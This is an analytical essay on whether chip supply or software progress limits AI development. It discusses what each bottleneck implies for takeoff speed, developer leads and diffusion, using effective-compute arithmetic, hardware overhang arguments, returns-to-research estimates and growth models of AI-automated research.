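# Whether Chips or Software Limit AI Progress, and What That Means for Takeoff Speed, Leads and Diffusion

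## What it means for chips or software to limit AI progress

AI systems have improved because developers have trained them on more and better chips, and because researchers have found better ways to use the chips they had, through new model designs, cleaner data and new training methods. Whether chips or methods limit progress matters in practice, for example for export controls on advanced chips. These controls could slow a country's AI development considerably if new methods help only on large amounts of hardware, but they matter much less if the methods also help on modest hardware, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of progress in language models, points out.

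A more ambitious argument in AI strategy holds that knowing whether chips or software limit progress would be enough to predict three outcomes: takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it; the lead of the best developer over its rivals; and diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developer that has it to others. On this view, if chips limit progress, takeoff would be slow, the developers with the most chips would take and keep the lead, and others would acquire a capability only about as fast as they acquire hardware. If software limits progress, takeoff would be fast, the lead would change hands, and capabilities would leak to other developers.

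### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the computing work that chips do, usually counted in arithmetic operations. AI developers use it to train models, to run experiments that test research ideas, and to run finished models. A shortage of chips limits all three, and the uses compete because a chip running a model for customers is not available for experiments. Most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The uses also overlap once AI systems do research themselves, because running a finished model can then be a way of doing research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the compute that runs AI researchers as a separate research input, alongside human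 labor and experiment compute.

Software progress is any gain in capability that does not come from more or better chips. People often call it "algorithmic progress", but much of it may come from better data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the broader term "software progress". It is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold.

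Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

E = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Say a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute, and call its methods that year A = 1. A year later its researchers can reach the same capability with a third of the compute, so A = 3, and it has enough chips to train with 400 units. Effective compute is now 3 × 400 = 1,200. With the old methods the developer would have needed 1,200 units of real compute to get a model this good. Of the twelvefold gain, chips supplied a factor of four and software a factor of three.

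The formula is a simplification, and it fits poorly in two cases. First, some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older methods grows with the compute used, so A depends on T. The formula instead treats A as a single number, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Second, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute. This looks like a rise in A, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not let the developer at the frontier get beyond that level with the compute it already has.

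Chips also affect both T and A. They supply T directly, and they help produce A because researchers need them to run the experiments that show which ideas work. A gain counted as software progress may therefore have taken a great many chips to discover.

### Bottlenecks and shares of past growth

Progress is compute-bound when its pace depends on the supply of chips, because better ideas alone add little. It is software-bound when its pace depends on the discovery of better software, because more chips alone add little. Both definitions concern how much one more chip or idea would add now, not which input contributed more to past progress, though the two are easy to confuse.

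Suppose that over a decade, training compute (T) grows 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency (A) grows tenfold. Effective compute (E = A × T) then grows 1,000-fold, and chips account for two of the three factors of ten. In this formula, doubling either A or T doubles E, however much each grew before, so neither is a bottleneck. The chips' larger share of past growth therefore doesn't show that they limit progress. To identify a bottleneck, an analyst needs to know how the inputs work together.

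The input that drove past progress may not be the one that limits progress now. Suppose a laboratory gets one useful result from each idea it tests, and each test takes one batch of chips. Three years ago its researchers had 100 ideas a month but chips for only 10 tests, so they got 10 results. Today they still have 100 ideas a month but have chips for 120 tests, so they get 100 results. All of that tenfold growth came from chips. But 20 batches now sit idle, so another idea would produce another result and another batch of chips would not. The laboratory became software-bound when it had chips for more than 100 tests a month.

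The reverse can happen too. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability C follows the rule

C = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Hold T at 100 and let A rise from 1 to 100. Capability climbs from 100 to 10,000, and software deserves all the credit. Now double A again. The smaller of the two numbers is still 100, and capability stays at 10,000. Double T instead, leaving A at 100, and capability goes to 20,000. In this world software explains all of the past growth and chips are the bottleneck. The paper also offers a reason not to read such a rule as a law of nature: researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected large training runs, and with a fixed stock of chips they might look for, and find, methods of another kind.

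Real inputs are rarely that rigid. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. In the laboratory example it is zero, because extra chips can't make up for a missing idea. If researchers can design experiments that need fewer chips, the elasticity is higher, and a chip shortage slows them without stopping them. Being compute-bound or software-bound is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change as one input outgrows the other.

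AI companies could use a fairly simple survey to estimate what limits their progress at the margin. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with both doubled. If doubling compute alone helps nearly as much as doubling both, the team is compute-bound. If doubling researchers alone does, the team is short of ideas and labor. If neither helps much alone but doubling both helps a lot, the inputs are complements in rough balance, and neither is the sole bottleneck.

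### Two meanings of "software-bound"

Two quite different ideas travel under the heading of software limits, and both have served as arguments for a fast takeoff.

One meaning is that software is the scarce input. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarises a talk given with Carl Shulman, uses the idea this way. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved to match. Sandberg's explanation is that the missing insights are rare and come in sequence. Ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, because each step depends on the results of the last experiment. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper. When the last insight arrives, there is a hardware overhang, meaning far more chips than the first human-level AI needs, so takeoff is fast.

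In the other, better software can drive AI progress without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether AI systems could become dramatically more capable on existing hardware. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, the improved AI does better research, and progress accelerates with compute held fixed. It would be fast because nobody would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

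These are nearly opposite views about how hard software progress is. Under the scarcity idea, it is slow and difficult, at least while people do the work, whereas under the engine idea it becomes plentiful once AI does the work. Each idea also has its own thought experiment. Software is scarce if adding many more chips to fixed software improves little, and it is an engine if capability keeps accelerating when research continues on a fixed supply of chips. A field could pass either test and fail the other. For example, more chips might be useless without better software, while software research also stalls without bigger experiments.

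The two views differ most clearly if human-level AI arrives early, on hardware that is already fully in use. In Sandberg's account, takeoff then starts gradually, because the first project has already bought about as many chips as it can afford and must wait for more. On the engine view, takeoff could still be abrupt, because better software lets the same machines run more and smarter AI researchers.

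The standard objection about compute bottlenecks applies only to the claim that software can drive AI progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the worry that progress needs compute-heavy experiments, so past some point research may not go any faster without more hardware. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies as a crux whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they can be shown to work only at large scale, a shortage of chips holds back software-driven progress. The objection doesn't affect the claim that software is the scarce input, because that claim doesn't depend on software progress being easy.

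It saves trouble to keep "software-bound" for scarcity and to call the engine by its own name.

### Leads and diffusion

A lead is the gap between the best developer and a rival, and its most familiar measure is time. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of AI capability. Such figures usually measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. Another measure is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 distinguishes the two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and warns that the second is a forecast, which depends on guesses about compute, talent and how much new AI speeds up research.

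The other measure is a ratio of effective compute. A developer with E = 1,000 has a tenfold lead over a rival with E = 100. To turn the ratio into months, one needs the rival's rate of growth:

lead in months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If the rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold lead in effective compute puts the leader 12 months ahead. If growth is a hundredfold a year, the same tenfold lead puts the leader only 6 months ahead.

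In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo concedes that his earlier argument, that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff, confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind at both cars' backs (discoveries that everyone can use), the gap in time shrinks considerably, even as the distance still grows a little.

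Diffusion is about how many others get a capability, and how soon. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat it as growth in the number of actors who can afford to train a model to a given level. Better methods and cheaper chips lower the cost of training to an existing capability, which they call the access effect. The same improvements let every developer, including the leader, get more from a given budget, which they call the performance effect. Suppose the leader trains with 900 units of compute and a follower with 100, both use the same methods, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two years the follower's effective compute is 900, enough to match the leader's original capability. The leader now has 8,100, so its lead is still ninefold.

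A follower can train a model from scratch, download an open-weight model, distill a rival's system or steal its parameters, and these methods require very different amounts of compute.

### What a common cause would predict

Set out in full, the claim looks like this.

| What limits progress | Takeoff | Leads | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slower | Stable, in line with chip holdings | Slow, and mainly to those with chips |
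| Software | Fast | Volatile | Quick and hard to contain |

If takeoff speed, leads and diffusion can each go one of two ways, there are eight possible combinations. If the bottleneck determines all three, two of these combinations should be common and the other six rare. A slow takeoff in which the lead keeps changing hands would be evidence against this claim, as would a fast one in which the developers with the most chips stay comfortably ahead throughout.

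If takeoff speed and leads are related only because both depend on whether chips or software limit progress, then among cases with the same bottleneck, speed should not help predict the size or stability of leads. If it does, the two are connected in some other way. One such connection is that a lead of a given ratio amounts to fewer months when growth is faster, whether chips or software are scarce. Fast takeoffs and short leads could therefore occur together without a common cause.

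Leads and diffusion overlap even more. In the example with 900 and 100 units, saying that the leader is 24 months ahead is the same as saying that its capability takes 24 months to reach the follower. A fair test would measure the lead as a ratio, or measure diffusion by how quickly a capability reaches developers well behind the nearest rival.

Each row of the table also has to rely on the same cause in every column. If the argument for fast takeoff is that software drives progress, but the argument for volatile leads is that insights are scarce and unpredictable, then the software row has two causes under one label. Because takeoff can happen only once, researchers can't count how often these outcomes occur together. They have to test each link separately, using past periods of progress and rivals with unequal access to chips.

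## Why the bottleneck would set takeoff speed

Two arguments connect the bottleneck to takeoff speed. The older one is about how many chips are already available when the first human-level AI arrives. A later one, from Forethought, is about how long each further round of improvement takes.

### Spare chips on the day of the breakthrough

Several AI researchers once forecast human-level AI from hardware trends alone. They reasoned that computing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software would probably follow within two more, which put human-level AI before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responded to this "hardware argument", whose weak step is the inference from cheap hardware to working software. Faster machines had brought gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but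 according to Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, better software often seemed to bring bigger ones.

They then considered what each bottleneck would imply for the period after the first human-level AI. More hardware lets a finished AI run faster, think better or exist in more copies, so its total intellectual output is roughly proportional to the chips it runs on. Takeoff speed therefore depends on how many chips are left over once the first copy is running.

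If hardware is the limit, the first project to succeed spends nearly all it can afford to run a single copy of its AI on something like the world's largest supercomputer. After that, the AI's output can grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware.

If software is the limit, spare chips (a "hardware overhang") will already exist when the breakthrough comes. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so those chips can immediately run many copies of the new system, or a few very fast ones.

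Computation per dollar on leading AI chips has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Suppose a project has a fixed budget that pays for enough computation to run one human-level AI in year 0. If the software is ready that year, the project starts with one copy and, at that rate, needs ten doublings, or 25 years, to reach about 1,000. If the software isn't ready until year 25, the project can run about 1,000 copies on the first day.

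Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be soft and a late one sharp. Someone optimistic about software should expect human-level AI soon, followed by growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while a pessimist should expect a long wait and then an explosion. Sandberg adds that a late but smooth takeoff is hard to argue for coherently. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, hardware that can run the AI far faster than a human thinks may already exist by the time someone designs it.

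The sharp version worried them more. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared, and whoever made the breakthrough would have a strong first-mover advantage and a reason to cut corners on safety. Cheap hardware would also let more groups build such a system, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out. Sandberg considered the options of preparing institutions in advance and even slowing hardware progress, but doubted that many people would pay to guard against something that seemed so unlikely.

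### Training costs and running costs

The 2010 argument needs some revision to apply to modern AI. It considers the hardware needed to run an AI, but developers today also have to train one, which takes far more compute than running a single copy. A company that spends as much as it can afford on training a model can therefore end up with enough chips to run millions of copies of it. In that case, the hardware-limited route also has an overhang.

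Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large it would be. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So the workforce is

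10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands.

This calculation assumes that the first AI as good as an expert researcher will cost about as much to run as current models. If it costs 1,000 times more, OpenAI could still run 20,000 of them, so there would still be an overhang. At 10,000 times more, the number falls to 2,000, which is about the size of a human research staff, and Shulman and Sandberg's soft takeoff would follow. A large premium is possible, since developers get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, but it probably wouldn't last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with software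 responsible for a substantial part. Even at the slowest of these rates, a 1,000-fold premium would be gone in a little over three years.

The capacity to run such workers is also growing faster than compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A company could use its chips this way without stopping training, because the figure of 20 million counts only the chips that OpenAI uses for running models. It would have to turn away customers, which is expensive. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it odd to assume that a developer will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies there, if the goal is for the AI to keep improving itself. That would be a good objection if the copies displaced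 the next training run, but they would run on chips that aren't used for training.

Trammell's July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide the work, coordinate and combine their results. This is a particular problem for Shulman and Sandberg, who argued that insights come in sequence. If so, a million copies of an AI may help as little as extra people do. Their late takeoff is sharp only if AI also shortens each step, by thinking faster than people or having better ideas, but some steps are experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

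### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) makes an argument that doesn't depend on an overhang. It starts from the fact that AI can help improve AI in three places, each with its own delay.

AI can write better software, including training algorithms, synthetic data and improvements to finished models. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. AI can also design better chips, but existing factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and print a stock of those chips. Davidson and colleagues base a rough estimate of this delay on Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, whose AI chip revenue has doubled about every 12 months. At that rate, printing as many chips as already exist takes about a year. Finally, AI and robots can produce more chips by building and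 running new factories, each of which takes years to build.

These loops could produce three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough by itself. In what Davidson and colleagues call an AI-technology explosion, better software is enough only when combined with better chip designs. A full-stack explosion also needs more factories. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip design and then chip production, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip design relies on specialist knowledge that passes from master to apprentice, and chip production needs capable robots.

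An explosion that needs more loops would be less sudden, even though an extra loop can only add to progress in any given scenario. If software is enough, AI progress takes off without waiting for new chips, but if it isn't, the explosion can't start until the new chips or factories arrive.

A sudden takeoff requires a large gain from each round of improvement as well as short delays between rounds. Three years allows twelve rounds of software improvement at three months each, three rounds of chip design at a year each, and one new generation of factories. If every round doubles AI capability, software multiplies it by 4,096, chip design by 8 and factories by 2. But if each software round adds only 10 percent, twelve rounds multiply capability by about 3, which is less than the factor of 8 from chip design. The software scenario therefore depends on whether software gains stay large on a fixed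 stock of chips.

The three-month delay isn't fixed either. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more, but that developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and that more efficient training reaches a given capability sooner. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI could shorten the hardware delays once it is advancing technology quickly.

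### How quickly more chips can arrive

If AI progress does have to wait for chips, the wait depends on how many the developer wants. Epoch AI estimates the time between planning an investment in compute and having it ready for use:

| Compute investment | What it requires | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
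| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of delay. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they fund a smaller step, see what it earns and then decide on the next one. As the steps get longer, growth slows. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer delays, Epoch AI expected it around 2035. Delays can be shorter when a company hurries. xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI's more optimistic *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth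 in compute will probably continue to 2030, though a shortage of chips or energy is among the credible reasons it might not.

Power for data centers was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production has become the tighter one, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Nearly all leading AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that demand had outstripped supply (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they feared overbuilding. New factories take two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so the lower spending still limits supply. Wei expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but the head of the memory maker SK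 Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

Data center construction has been less of a problem. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power can become the limit again, since chips sit unused without electricity.

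Even so, the world's computing capacity is growing quickly. At 2.6-fold a year, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over seven years, compared with 25 years in the fixed-budget example above. A takeoff limited by chip supply growing at this rate would be slower than a software explosion, but still fast.

A leading developer can also increase its computing power faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of existing chips. The world has AI computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the leading AI developers don't use most of it (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) models takeoff with capability depending on training compute and algorithms. Even with this focus on compute, Davidson put about a 25 percent chance on AI going from being able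 to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year. In those fast cases, developers training on a larger share of the world's existing chips played a central role. This seriously weakens the claim that a compute bottleneck makes takeoff slow, but only temporarily, because a developer that already uses most of the world's chips can't increase its share much further.

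### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if growth in compute slowed. It measures progress by the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

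In their model, task length depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

where X is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to X^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to hold steady, A^β has to grow exactly as fast as X^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of X. If the growth rate of experiment compute halves, so does the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. When training compute slows as well, the growth of task length halves too, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

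They then use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80 percent reliability would take seven years longer than on the old trend.

The crucial assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They checked how task length responds to training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same methods. One common slope fitted both families well, with some leveling off at the top. But this check holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether better algorithms come from chips or researchers. *Measuring AI Ability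 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the task-length measure, predicted a milder slowdown because developers short of compute would put more money into algorithms.

More recent data fit the model poorly. According to Chan and colleagues, task length has doubled about every three months since 2024, or about sixteenfold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI, task length and compute had grown at nearly the same rate. If that pattern had continued, compute would now be growing about sixteenfold a year too. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, which may mean fourfold growth in computing power because computation is getting cheaper. Spending is an imperfect measure of the research compute in the model, but the gap between fourfold and sixteenfold growth is large. Something besides compute growth probably sped up progress,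 and if it continues, a chip shortage in 2028 would delay progress less than the model predicts.

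## Growth models of AI research with a fixed stock of chips

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, better software lets those chips do more research by running more or better AI researchers. But as software improves, further improvements get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows if the second is. Economists already had growth models for weighing the two effects, and several groups have applied them to AI.

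### The returns-to-research condition

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrate both outcomes with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write 18, so progress slows. Now suppose those doublings take only three papers and 4.5 papers instead. They last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and each further doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. In the model, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

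Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The boundary between them is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, because the number of researchers also doubles.

The general version has the same form as the equation in the forecasts of a compute slowdown, with research labor L in place of experiment compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ

A now stands for software quality in general, while λ still measures how much extra input helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With fixed chips and AI doing all the research, the supply of labor is proportional to software quality, so A can stand in for L. Dividing by A then gives

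growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

As Chan and colleagues point out, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

The returns to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. It is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles software quality. Since AI is the research input, this in turn more than doubles the research input, and progress accelerates. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fading case and 1.7 in the explosive one.

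Software progress can be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. They think this roughly matches the recent pace of AI progress from chips and software combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

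The equation can reach infinity on a definite date because it includes no delays. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that reaching infinity on a definite date requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly toward zero. Training runs that last months are therefore an obstacle, unless developers use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model.

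The equation may also underestimate AI progress. When labor is chips multiplied by efficiency, the workforce grows but its members never get smarter. AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the result as something like a lower bound.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from periods when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research input, usually the number of researchers. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add gains that these figures miss and get a range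 of about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips is fixed.

The figure that people quote most often, 1.2, comes from a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the image recognition estimate and adjust it five times:

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Image recognition data | 1.4 |
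| Double it | Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | No new scales of hardware, where easy gains might be waiting | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put about a 60 percent chance on r starting above 1.

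Small changes to these steps can move the final r from above 1 to below it. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 lowers the final r to about 1.0, and using 2.5 raises it to about 1.5. The cut for experiment compute is a judgment call, and it matters even more for whether chips limit progress. If that step cut r by half instead of by a quarter, the final r would be about 0.8, and progress would fade.

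Better statistics of the same kind probably can't settle this, because the data contain no period in which the number of researchers grew while computing power stayed fixed. The two grew together throughout. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find some evidence that r is above 1, but they consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommend experiments instead.

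### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over the research. In their model, research output R depends on experiment compute K as well as labor:

R = K^a × L^(1−a)

with a = 0.5. Since K is fixed, only half of any proportional increase in labor carries through to research output, and r becomes λ(1−a)/β. Their central values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2.

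The simulation has two other important inputs. One is how much software progress speeds up on the day AI takes over the research, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The other is how much further software can improve before it reaches its limits. This ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten, based largely on rough guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human does.

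They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. A "year of AI progress" means the combined gains from chips and software in a recent year. They assume software supplied half of those gains, so with a fixed stock of chips, three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

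The initial jump accounts for most of this result. With the central values, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, so the loop barely accelerates. To fit six years of software progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before, on average. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, the initial speedup alone exceeds 6 about 60 percent of the time. It exceeds 20, enough for ten years of AI progress, about 17 percent of the time. The full simulation gives nearly the same results. Showing that r is slightly below 1 would therefore change the forecast for the first year less than showing that the initial jump is small.

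The size of that jump depends heavily on experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor with no more chips for experiments. Their formula gives a 15-fold speedup, because thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5 = 5.5 and having 30 times as many workers multiplies it by 30^0.3 = 2.8. Surveys of AI researchers gave speedups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have already made some of the easier improvements.

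The model could also underestimate progress, because it holds compute constant and a real developer would keep buying chips. Steady percentage growth in the chip supply would add to progress and stop it from fading to nothing. But it wouldn't make a loop with r below 1 keep accelerating, because the extra growth is only steady.

### The ceiling on research with fixed compute

Davidson and Houlden's formula has no ceiling. With enough labor, research output can rise without limit on a single chip, which is just what the objection about compute bottlenecks denies. Davidson's response to that objection, published by Forethought, puts it in terms of a more general formula:

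R = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The new parameter ρ describes how easily labor can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to Davidson and Houlden's. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

To find the ceiling, measure both inputs relative to today, so that K = L = 1 and R = 1. Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. For negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the labor term disappears. What remains is

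R = a^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2) = 4, so an unlimited supply of researchers could make research at most four times as fast as today. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
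| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Once research output R nears its ceiling, it can't rise enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, so progress slows. Any negative ρ therefore ends the explosion eventually. Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit the speedup to about six times. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15.

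Davidson gives several reasons to think that AI research is less constrained than a factory. Most of the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, but the explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI would bring smarter and faster ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Businesses also tend to substitute one input for another more easily in the long run, once they have reorganized around the input they have most of, and millions of fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize in weeks.

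A more fundamental reply is that experiments are the scarce input, and better software reduces the compute each one needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so K isn't really fixed. One objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models teach anything useful, and better software doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these large experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it is based on the worldwide number of experiments, and a leading company whose budget grew along with its models may still run as many as before. It is also uncertain whether results from small models carry over to large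 ones, since some of the biggest past gains came from algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

Davidson also argues that AI companies need only one route that avoids the bottleneck. They might design better experiments, generate better data or build better tools around existing models, and would choose whichever route made the best use of abundant labor. Finally, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible given everything that unlimited researchers could do, such as stopping failed experiments early. This last argument is weaker because it comes close to assuming the answer, and critics who believe in a low ceiling can accept the result that Davidson finds implausible.

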